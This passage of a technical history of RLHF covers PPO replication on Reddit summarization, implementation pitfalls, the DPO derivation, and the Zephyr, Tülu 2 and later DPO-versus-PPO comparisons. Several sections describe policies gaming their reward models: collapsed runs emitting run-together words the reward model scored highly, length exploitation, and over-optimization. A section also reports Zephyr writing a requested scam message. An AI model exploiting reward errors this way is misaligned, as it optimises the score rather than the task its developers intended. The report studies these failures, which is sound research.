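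The team had GPT-3.5 compare the finished policies' summaries with the human-written ones. The win rate rose with model size, and the best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B Pythia models both did better than the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released, but they are about two and five times as large, so this doesn't show that the open pipeline equals OpenAI's at the same size.

PPO summaries were also longer than SFT summaries, and GPT-3.5 tended to choose longer ones. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the models at matched lengths, and PPO still won at every length. Most of the 2023 projects had weaker evidence that PPO did more than lengthen answers.

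None of the 25 details the team listed concerns Adam's constant $\varepsilon$. They used AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, apparently without the TensorFlow-style change. That change matters for matching OpenAI's 2019 curves, but PPO can evidently work without it, at least at a learning rate about a fifth of the one OpenAI used for the style tasks.

### The runs that failed

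Two of the four 1B runs ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had started running words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The reward model gave high scores to this text even though readers would not want it, as happened with StackLLaMA's backticks.

The failed runs looked like the best 1B runs when judged by reward alone. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, KL divergences of 50 and 85 lowered the total reward by 2.5 and 4.25 points, but the reward model's scores had risen by more than that. According to Hugging Face's TRL documentation, the total reward should keep going up if training works as intended, and the failed runs would have passed that test.

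Reward model accuracy wouldn't have predicted the collapses either. The 1B reward models' accuracy varied by only about 0.2 percentage points across the four seeds, yet half of the PPO runs worked and half collapsed. Agreement with GPT-3.5 was a better warning, since the 1B reward models agreed with it only 37% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Huang and colleagues concluded that these models had captured different preferences, which is odd given that they agreed with human labelers 63% of the time.

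Depending on the seed, a researcher who ran PPO once at 1B could have concluded that it worked or that it was hopeless. Most of the 2023 projects didn't report repeated runs with the same settings, so it is hard to tell how much luck affected their results.

### Details that can break a run

Of their PPO details, Huang and colleagues tested only reward whitening by running PPO both with and without it. Whitening made summaries shorter and lowered the win rate, but the win rate differed little at matched lengths. The summaries may have become shorter because whitening can make the reward for each token before the last slightly negative, so every extra token adds a small penalty. For example, if a 30-token summary gets a score of 3 at its last token and zero elsewhere, the rewards have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Whitening then turns each zero into −0.09 and the final score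 into about 5.5.

The arguments for the other details come from how the algorithm works, OpenAI's code and earlier research. For several of these details, it is fairly clear what goes wrong without them.

Language models end a text with a special end token. Many open programs reused it for padding because GPT-2 has no padding token. Supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, so when the two share a token, it also ignores the end token in every example. The model never learns to stop, and it often keeps adding text to a finished summary. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to end their summaries.

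**Where the program reads the reward.** A reward model outputs a number at every token, but training adjusts only the one at the end token. A 1B reward model gave these numbers for the last words of a summary that ended in "leave me alone?":

| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The correct score is 0.65. The program finds it by locating the first padding token and going back one place. If the end token is also used for padding, the program treats it as the first padding token, goes back to the question mark and reads 0.24. Stopping two places early gives −1.83, which would make a good summary look bad, and the run would continue despite these errors.

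**Summaries that never end.** If the policy doesn't produce an end token within the limit of 53 tokens, there is no valid score to read. Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a fixed reward of −1, which they suspected OpenAI had also done. This works once typical scores are above −1, but one summary from their 1B SFT model scored −3.4, so early in a run a policy could do better by never finishing. Their final policies did learn to finish, and TRL has since changed the rule. Hugging Face's older documentation, *PPOv2 Trainer*, describes replacing the score with a fixed penalty, while the current *PPO Trainer* describes subtracting the penalty from the score the unfinished text received. The reward model's outputs at tokens other than the end token are almost always negative, so subtracting usually leaves unfinished summaries with a low reward.

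Many models use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. With dropout on, two passes over the same text with the same weights give different probabilities. A token could have a probability of 0.30 when the policy generates it and 0.24 when the training code recomputes it. PPO's ratio of new to old probability would then be 0.8, at the edge of the clipping range, before any training has happened. The KL penalty becomes unreliable for the same reason. Turning dropout off fixes the problem, and a simple test is whether every ratio is 1 before the first update.

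Huang and colleagues started the value model from the reward model, as OpenAI had done. They cited earlier research showing that this improves the policy's first updates and reduces drift, but did not test it themselves. It is only a partial solution because the copied value model's early predictions are far too low. By the numbers above, it would predict −4.63 at the word "leave" for a summary that goes on to score 0.65. This fits the MOSS-RLHF team's finding that training the value model before the policy made the start of a run more stable.

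**Formatting the prompt.** Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so a prompt that ends with a space after "TL;DR:" can make generation behave strangely. The program puts the space at the start of the summary instead. One example post had 519 tokens, over the limit of 512. The program dropped its last paragraph, leaving 449 tokens, so that the text didn't stop mid-sentence.

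Some of the difficulty came from interpreting OpenAI's description. The 2020 paper gives the spread of the reward layer's initial weights as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the width of the model, while the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. Huang and colleagues call this a typo, but the two agree if the paper gives a variance and the code a standard deviation. Someone who took the paper's number as a standard deviation would initialize the reward layer of a model of width 1,280 with weights about 36 times too small.

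### From summaries to chat

Hugging Face based TRL's current PPO trainer on the summarization work and tested it on the 1B model, starting from Huang and colleagues' SFT and reward models. In the earlier test, GPT-3.5 preferred the PPO summaries to the human-written ones 52.8% of the time, compared with 34.4% for the SFT model. The current documentation reports 64.7% for PPO and 33.0% for SFT, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. PPO also gave a clear gain in this second implementation, even at the size where half of the original runs had collapsed. The earlier documentation lists a 6.9B test as unfinished because the machines were reassigned to other jobs. TRL now classes its PPO trainer as experimental.

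These results show that researchers outside OpenAI could get PPO to work with public code, public data and no search over learning rates, which weakens the idea that the algorithm depends on some unpublished trick. They are weaker evidence about chat assistants, since Huang and colleagues chose summarization partly because it is easier. Summaries are short, so runs are faster. Bad summaries also usually have obvious faults, such as missing points or invented facts, while 800 lines of generated code are much harder to judge.

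Reward model accuracy doesn't explain the difference in difficulty, since the 6.9B reward model, at 69%, was about as accurate as the ones open groups had trained on chat data. But a summarizing policy has less room to exploit its reward model's errors. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments with longer answers, much of PPO's reward gain came from writing more, and a policy limited to 53 tokens can't gain much that way. It also faces only one kind of task, so it can't exploit a reward model that scores code higher than conversation, as Tencent's did.

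The run lengths fit this explanation. The Pythia policies trained for about 1,950 rounds of 512 answers, while AlpacaFarm's were best after 40 to 80 rounds of the same size and then got worse. The Pythia runs used a lower learning rate, so the two aren't directly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

Getting the details right is therefore necessary for a chat model but may not be enough. Dropout, padding and end tokens matter for any kind of output, but the 53-token limit and the fixed penalty for exceeding it suit short summaries and would need rethinking for a model that sometimes writes a page.

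## The move to DPO and other offline methods

While some researchers worked out how to run PPO reliably, others tried to learn from the same preference data without it. In April and May 2023, four groups published simpler substitutes. One was Stanford's DPO, and by November the Allen Institute for AI had used it to train a 70B chat model.

### Ranking answers instead of running PPO

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) replaced PPO with a repeated cycle. The current model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the current model trains on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. AlpacaFarm tested a single round of this under the name expert iteration. RAFT keeps the reward model and the sampling but drops the value model, the advantages and the clipped objective. Generating, scoring and training run as separate steps,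 so only one model has to be in memory at a time.

Dong and colleagues said they wanted to avoid PPO's instability, its inefficiency and the memory needed to hold four models. Their method also used only the order of the reward model's scores, so the scale of the rewards didn't matter. In AlpacaFarm, reward scale was part of the reason the KL coefficient had to change tenfold between simulated and human labels.

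At Alibaba, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, named similar problems: PPO's sensitivity to its settings and its need for four models. Their method scores each answer by the policy's average log-probability per token, $p_i$, and penalizes any pair in the wrong order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\ p_i - p_j)$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt. If the worse answer has an average log-probability of −0.7 and the better one −0.9, the pair adds 0.2 to the loss. Once the better answer has the higher average log-probability, the pair adds nothing. The full loss also includes the supervised fine-tuning loss on the highest-scoring answer. The answers can come from the model itself, from ChatGPT or from people.

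RRHF normally samples all its new answers before training starts. On eight A100s, sampling and training each took four to six hours. A variant that kept sampling from the policy during training took about 30 hours. When people compared RRHF with a PPO model trained using trlX's settings, RRHF won 27% of comparisons, lost 25% and tied the rest. But the PPO baseline may have been weak, since it raised the average reward model score from −1.18 to −1.03, while picking the best of four answers from the starting model gave −0.97.

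Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, worked at Google on OpenAI's Reddit summarization task. Their loss asks for a margin between the log-probabilities of the better and the worse answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - \log \pi_\phi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\phi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\phi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The margin $\delta$ is 1 in their experiments. The second term, with weight $\lambda$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in PPO's advantage estimate), is the ordinary supervised training loss on a target answer $y_{\text{ref}}$. This term keeps the model near its starting point without keeping a reference model in memory.

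SLiC-HF has two versions. In the sample-and-rank version, the SFT model writes eight summaries per post and a trained ranking model decides which are better. This version needs about 800,000 new summaries, nearly as many as the million in OpenAI's PPO run, but they all come from one unchanging model, so many machines can generate them at once. PPO has to stop generating after each batch of 512 to update the policy. The direct version trains on the existing human-labeled pairs and needs neither new summaries nor a ranking model.

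Zhao and colleagues wrote that PPO's extra networks limit the size of the model one can train, that generating answers inside the training loop is slow, and that tuning PPO takes "niche expertise". Because they considered PPO hard to implement correctly, they didn't build their own baseline and instead compared their summaries with those from OpenAI's 6B PPO model. People preferred the summaries of a 770-million-parameter model trained with sample-and-rank SLiC-HF 66% of the time. With a reward model in place of the ranking model, they preferred the SLiC-HF summaries 56% of the time, but this preference was not statistically significant. Both SLiC-HF models wrote slightly longer summaries than OpenAI's model, and at matched lengths their results were similar to PPO's.

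The direct version's loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer and never settled at a stable length. The team suspected this happened because other models had written the summaries in the human-labeled pairs. Stopping training at the right checkpoint produced summaries that scored well with the ranking model, although they averaged 41 words, compared with 24 for the SFT model.

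### Deriving DPO

The direct version of SLiC-HF was the only one of these methods that needed no new answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a loss that also works on fixed pairs, and derived it from the objective that PPO tries to maximize. That objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

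For any reward function $r$, there is a formula for the policy that maximizes this:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

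Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 1.2 and 0.4. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factors are $e^{2.4} \approx 11.0$ and $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$, and $Z$ is about 6.6. The best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.832 and 0.168.

Solving the formula for the reward gives:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

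Putting this expression back into $J$ confirms that $\pi^*$ is the best policy:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The formula for $\pi^*$ is no use for training directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

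$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

In the example, the log-ratios are $\ln(0.832/0.5) \approx 0.51$ and $\ln(0.168/0.5) \approx -1.09$. Half of their difference is 0.8, the same as the gap between the rewards of 1.2 and 0.4.

The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\phi$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and use the difference in the pairwise loss:

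$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the loss that trains a reward model, except that the policy's own probabilities now supply the scores.

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted chance of the labeler's choice is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the labeler preferred the first answer and a few updates raise its probability to 0.6. The log-ratios are now 0.18 and −0.22, half their difference is 0.20, the predicted chance is 0.55, and the loss is 0.60.

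If many labelers compare these two answers and 69% choose the first, the average loss is lowest when the predicted chance is 0.69. The policy then gives the first answer a probability of 0.832, the same as a perfect reward model and a perfect run of PPO would produce. If only one labeler compares them, as in most datasets, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the chosen answer approaches 1.

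Each pair's update is scaled by a weight equal to 1 minus the predicted chance of the labeler's choice, so updates shrink as the policy's predictions improve. In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.45 after the first few updates. Rafailov and colleagues reported that without this weight, raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones can make the model's text degenerate.

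The DPO paper also uses the derivation to explain PPO's instability. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ acts as a baseline reward for each prompt. It doesn't affect which policy is best, but leaving it in makes PPO's updates noisy, and the value model meant to remove it can be hard to train. Tencent's reward model had a similar problem, with average scores that differed between coding and other tasks. In DPO, any such offset cancels within each pair of responses.

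### What DPO removes

| Method | Models in memory | New answers | Main settings besides learning rate and epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | every round | KL coefficient, clipping range, $\lambda$, reward and advantage normalization, value model's learning rate, rollout batch |
| RAFT | 1 at a time | every round | answers per prompt, temperature, batch size |
| RRHF | 1 or 2 | usually before training | answers per prompt, sampling method |
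| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | 1 | before training | answers per prompt, margin, weight of the supervised term |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 1 | none | margin, weight of the supervised term |
| DPO | 2 | none | $\beta$ |

By the memory count used earlier, DPO needs 84 GB for a 7B model, half as much as PPO. Training code can also save the reference model's 14 GB by computing that model's probabilities once in advance, because the answers never change.

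DPO also removes several sources of silent bugs. Because it doesn't generate text during training, there is no sampling temperature to match and no minimum length to distort the KL estimate. The code also doesn't have to find the right token at which to read a reward. Dropout and padding can still cause errors, since DPO, like PPO, compares probabilities from two models.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Although they had barely tuned DPO's $\beta$, GPT-4 preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. In direct comparisons, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. PPO's summaries got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO's held up better.

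The evidence against PPO is weaker on Anthropic's dialogue data. Rafailov and colleagues tested a public PPO model trained with trlX's example code instead of training their own. They found no prompt or temperature that made it better than an untuned 2.8B Pythia model. The problem may have been that particular model, since trlX's developers had beaten SFT models with PPO on the same kind of data. The team then used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well.

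### Five months of little use

DPO's code was far simpler than PPO's, but open groups were slow to adopt it. Nathan Lambert, who worked on RLHF at Hugging Face, wrote in Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* that the first widely noticed DPO model, Zephyr, came five months after DPO was published.

During that time, the strongest evidence still favored PPO. Meta had used it for Llama 2-Chat in July 2023, with far more money and human labels than open groups had. Ahead of AI's *LLM Training*, a newsletter article covering papers up to October 2023, lists DPO as one of six alternatives to standard RLHF and says it remained to be seen whether any would be worthwhile in practice. No model trained without RLHF competed with Llama 2 yet. The DPO paper had also left open whether the method would work on much larger models.

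Hugging Face published an example that applied DPO to the Stack Exchange data behind StackLLaMA. That data still had the weaknesses of votes as preference labels, so a simpler algorithm alone could not produce a good general assistant.

### Zephyr

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face, October 2023) described a 7B chat model trained without human labels. It started from Mistral 7B, which matched much larger LLaMA models on many tests. For supervised fine-tuning, the team cut 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5 down to about 200,000, removing many in which GPT-3.5 said things like "I don't have personal experiences" before answering simple questions.

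The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Several models wrote the answers, and GPT-4 rated them for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The team used the top-rated answer as the preferred one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one, which made the pairs more varied and harder than always rejecting the worst.

Training typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours, less than a seventh of StackLLaMA's full PPO run. At about $4 per GPU-hour, this would cost $128 to $256.

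Hugging Face measured the results with AlpacaEval and with MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10:

| Mistral 7B trained with | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT, then three epochs of DPO (the released Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

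Tunstall and colleagues called the gain from one epoch of DPO large on both benchmarks, but on AlpacaEval it was 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 on each score. The released model shows a clearer gain. Extra SFT on the same preference data made the model worse, and AlpacaFarm's binary FeedME had failed in much the same way.

After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked every training pair correctly, a sign of strong overfitting, but its benchmark scores kept improving with more epochs. However, when SFT had lasted longer than one epoch, extra DPO training made the model worse. DPO had fewer settings than PPO, but the number of epochs at each stage still needed testing.

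Zephyr beat the 70B Llama 2-Chat's score of 6.86 on MT-Bench but fell slightly short of its 92.7% on AlpacaEval. It was much weaker than the proprietary models in math and coding. GPT-4 had both labeled the training pairs and judged the results, and the same overlap had inflated PPO's gain in AlpacaFarm's simulator. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 favors long answers, even incorrect ones, and models trained on its own outputs.

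The team had trained the DPO model only for helpfulness. When asked to write a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes. MOSS-RLHF's PPO-max model had refused a similar request, probably because its preference data covered harmlessness.

### Tülu 2

A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues tested whether the recipe would work on larger models in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023). They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on a mixture of 326,154 instruction examples to make Tülu 2, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's settings. To their surprise, the settings for a 7B model also gave stable training at 70B. The 70B DPO run took about seven days on a 512-core TPUv3, a cluster of Google's AI chips.

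| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, SFT to DPO | 6.30 to 6.27 | 6.70 to 7.00 | 7.49 to 7.89 |
| AlpacaEval, SFT to DPO | 73.9% to 85.1% | 78.9% to 89.5% | 86.6% to 95.1% |
| Increase in answer length | 15% | 37% | 40% |
| Multilingual questions (TydiQA), SFT to DPO | 46.4 to 44.5 | 53.2 to 39.7 | 53.6 to 35.8 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8 to 11 points at every model size, but MT-Bench didn't improve at 7B. DPO also made answers longer, which probably explains some of the AlpacaEval gain, as it may have for PPO in AlpacaFarm. Scores for factual knowledge, reasoning and coding changed little. Scores on multilingual questions dropped severely, which Ivison and colleagues linked to mostly English training data. Across their seven main tests, the 70B model's average fell by 1.7 points after DPO.

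They also found that UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and dropped the test from their comparisons. Zephyr's score on TruthfulQA, the best among the 7B models Hugging Face compared, is therefore unreliable.

Ivison and colleagues found DPO training stable but stressed that it needs a low learning rate. They used $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the same rate MOSS-RLHF used for its PPO policy and a fortieth of the peak rate in Zephyr's supervised stage. Someone who started DPO at an ordinary fine-tuning rate could have concluded that the method didn't work.

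### Why researchers switched

Some of the people who moved to DPO had built the PPO tools. Edward Beeching and Younes Belkada, who had led StackLLaMA, and Leandro von Werra, who had started TRL, all worked on Zephyr, and the team trained it with TRL. Costa Huang also co-wrote Zephyr, but he kept working on PPO and published the Pythia summarization results five months later. Lambert co-wrote both Zephyr and Tülu 2, and both papers thank Eric Mitchell and Rafael Rafailov, two of DPO's creators, for their advice.

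The reasons given at the time for moving to DPO were mostly practical. Ivison and colleagues chose it because it was simple to implement and wrote that it could train large models on human feedback without PPO's engineering complexity. Tunstall and colleagues noted that it needed no sampling and only a few hours of training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still lists simpler implementation and more stable training as DPO's advantages.

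Compute alone is a weaker explanation for the move to DPO, since in AlpacaFarm DPO needed only slightly less compute than a PPO run stopped at its best point. DPO saved more by sparing groups the search for good PPO settings and the failed runs.

The move to DPO came in autumn 2023, when the available data and base models changed. The papers on UltraFeedback and Mistral 7B both appeared that October, and Lambert later credited UltraFeedback with unlocking a lot of progress in open chat models. PPO's difficulty doesn't explain the timing, since PPO was just as hard to run in June.

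Before that, good preference data was hard to get, even for those willing to pay. In Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, Lambert recalled that Hugging Face bought human preference data to share with other researchers, paying extra for labelers in the United States. Contracts and legal discussions slowed some releases and stopped others. He compared it to buying a sandwich and having the shop tell you whether you can eat it. Labels from GPT-4 didn't require a data vendor, although Lambert noted that training on them technically broke most model providers' terms of use.

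Better data could help PPO as well. Xwin-LM, another open project that autumn, applied PPO to AI-generated preferences. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, its 70B model won 95.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 95.1% for the Tülu 2 model trained with DPO, but scored lower on MT-Bench (7.53 to 7.89). The projects used different data, so these results don't show which algorithm is better, but they do suggest that groups with good preference data could succeed with either and chose DPO because it was less work. Neither the Zephyr team nor the Tülu 2 team ran PPO on UltraFeedback, and Ivison and colleagues left that comparison to future work.

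### What training on fixed pairs gives up

Dong and colleagues had already explained why RAFT keeps generating new answers during training. A policy trained on a fixed dataset can match the best possible policy only if the dataset covers the answers that the best policy would give, which is difficult because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. PPO and RAFT sample from the current policy, so the reward model at least scores new behavior as it appears in the samples. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the policy can develop a behavior that no pair discourages.

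The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. With $\beta = 0.1$, suppose training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability by 4 and lowered the rejected answer's by 2. The difference is 6, and the loss is about 0.44. If training has instead lowered the two log-probabilities by 2 and 8, the difference and the loss are the same, but both answers have become less likely, and the probability has moved to answers that no one compared.

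The answers in fixed pairs also often come from other models. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the SFT model had written both answers in each pair. When it hadn't, they recommended fine-tuning it on the preferred answers before running DPO, to bring it closer to the data. Zephyr's team skipped this step. When they tested extra training on the top-rated answers, the model's scores fell, though they didn't try running DPO afterwards. OpenAssistant's team had suspected a similar mismatch in their reward model's training data.

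DPO also trains models entirely on labelers' preferences, including their biases. Lambert explained how this made models wordier. GPT-4 tends to prefer text like its own, so the preferred answers in synthetic datasets mostly came from OpenAI's models or resembled their style, and training made that style more likely. By April 2024, some small open models had implausibly high scores on automatic benchmarks, and AlpacaEval had added a correction for length. Lambert also quoted Qwen's developers as finding that DPO improved their models in human preference tests but lowered their benchmark scores. Rafailov and colleagues had seen a slight drop in DPO's win rate late in training and asked whether it was reward over-optimization. Later experiments found over-optimization in DPO too.

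In the same article, Lambert wrote that many new papers were finding fresh data important for the best results, either new answers from the current policy or new labels from a retrained reward model. He thought this might be the biggest development in RLHF research that year. The Allen Institute's next major release, *Tulu 3* (2024), kept DPO as the step after supervised fine-tuning for models of up to 405 billion parameters. It added a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which brought back sampling from the current policy.

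## Later comparisons: was PPO at fault, or the 2023 implementations?

The groups that moved to DPO in late 2023 had not tested it against a well-tuned PPO implementation on the same data. Some open groups had kept sampling new answers during training. In November 2023, Banghua Zhu and colleagues released Starling-7B, a chat model trained with reinforcement learning on preference labels from AI models, and reported gains in helpfulness and harmlessness. In 2024, other researchers compared DPO and PPO again with better code, and some asked whether language models needed all of PPO's components.

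### Three settings that helped PPO on code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, investigated why DPO was winning academic benchmarks when ChatGPT and Claude, the most successful products, relied on PPO. They ran DeepSpeed-Chat's PPO code with a batch size of 64 as a baseline, then added advantage normalization, a larger batch, and a slowly updated reference model, in that order. The reference model's weights were a running average of the policy's, so the KL penalty no longer tied the policy to its starting point.

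They tested each version on Anthropic's dialogue data with Llama 2 7B and on two sets of programming problems with Code Llama 34B. The programming tasks needed no reward model. On APPS, one of those two sets, a program earned 10 points if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

| | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
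| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

The dialogue score comes from OpenAssistant's reward model, which was not used in training. The APPS columns show the share of problems solved within five attempts, and the CodeContest column shows the share solved within 1,000.

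On code, baseline PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model, but PPO with the full set of changes solved more than the SFT model. A group that stopped at the baseline would have concluded that PPO was useless for programming. The changes mattered much less on dialogue, where the baseline already achieved over 90% of the total improvement. Their absence therefore explains failures on code better than it explains the modest chat models of 2023.

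Batch size may matter more for code because so few attempts succeed. If 4% of programs pass their tests, a batch of 64 contains about two or three successes, and the update depends heavily on which ones they are. The moving reference model loosens the constraint that MOSS-RLHF called the key factor in stable training. This makes sense when tests supply the reward, because the policy has no reward model to exploit and gains little from staying near its starting point.

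PPO's advantage also depended on model size. On introductory APPS problems, PPO beat the SFT model by 5.8 points at 34B and 2.7 points at 13B. At 7B, the size most open groups used, it scored 29.4%, slightly below the SFT model's 30.0%. Xu and colleagues' claim that PPO surpassed other methods in all cases is therefore too strong.

PPO beat DPO throughout. GPT-4 preferred PPO's dialogue answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new answers from the latest model and labels them for another round of training, narrowed the gap to 36% against 28%. On CodeContest, where models could submit ten programs per problem after screening 1,000, PPO solved 22.4%, the SFT model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. The ordinary DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. It may have scored zero because DPO needed different settings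 for this task, as PPO had.

### DPO and answers outside its training pairs

The DPO loss can fall even when both answers in a pair become less likely. Xu and colleagues used this weakness to prove that every policy PPO could reach by fully optimizing a well-fitted reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but so do some policies that PPO would never produce.

Their example has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0, and the only preference pair favors the first answer over the second. If the policy gives those two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss is:

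$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss is lowest whenever $b = 0$, regardless of the size of $a$. A policy that gives the first answer a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore has the minimum loss, although nobody judged the third answer. PPO can't reach that policy because the KL penalty is infinite when a policy gives any probability to an answer with a reference probability of 0.

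The proof shows only that the loss allows such a policy, and training might not find one. Real language models also give every answer at least a tiny probability. But in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside its preference pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated unfamiliar answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favoring them.

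Xu and colleagues then tried the Safe RLHF project's preference data, preferring the safer answer whenever either one was unsafe. They began with a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca's examples, which gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5%, and DPO only to 55.4%. DPO's rate rose to 71.8% when the model was first fine-tuned on safe answers from the preference data, and to 80.8% when pairs with two unsafe answers were also removed. After four rounds of iterative DPO, the model gave safe answers 99.9% of the time but was much less helpful than the PPO model.

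Much of DPO's trouble here came from a mismatch between the SFT model and the preference pairs, which better data preparation can reduce. Rafailov and colleagues had recommended the same kind of fine-tuning in the original DPO paper. But iterative DPO needs new answers and a reward model to label them, so it loses much of the simplicity that had attracted open groups to DPO.

### Better data helped more than PPO

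In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the data, algorithm, reward model and prompts used in preference training. They started from the 13B Tülu 2 SFT model and averaged scores over six categories of test, including coding, truthfulness and safety. Nathan Lambert, one of the team, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that people had told him privately that PPO beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average". The team wanted to check that open groups weren't holding themselves back by staying with DPO.

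| Training after SFT | Average score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | |
| DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 58.1 | +1.3 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| PPO with a 70B reward model | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| The same, with added math and code prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

Switching to better data improved results more than twice as much as switching from DPO to PPO. The team ran DPO on 14 datasets, including several that the 2023 projects had used. Stack Exchange votes raised the average by only 1.0 point, and AlpacaFarm's human labels lowered it by 0.6, so the 2023 groups would probably have had modest results on these tests with either algorithm. Labels from volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1.

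Label quality mattered more than the number of labels. HelpSteer, with 9,270 human-labeled pairs, did as well as HH-RLHF with 158,530. In both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, each answer is rated separately on several attributes, and the ratings are then combined. Nectar, the dataset behind Starling-7B, averaged 59.2, second to UltraFeedback.

Ivison and colleagues compared the algorithms on five datasets, training PPO's reward model on exactly the pairs that DPO trained on. PPO scored higher with all five, but by an average of only 0.7 points, and by 0.1 on HH-RLHF. On average, it scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average advantage of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where it lost less safety than DPO did. On math problems, the PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning.

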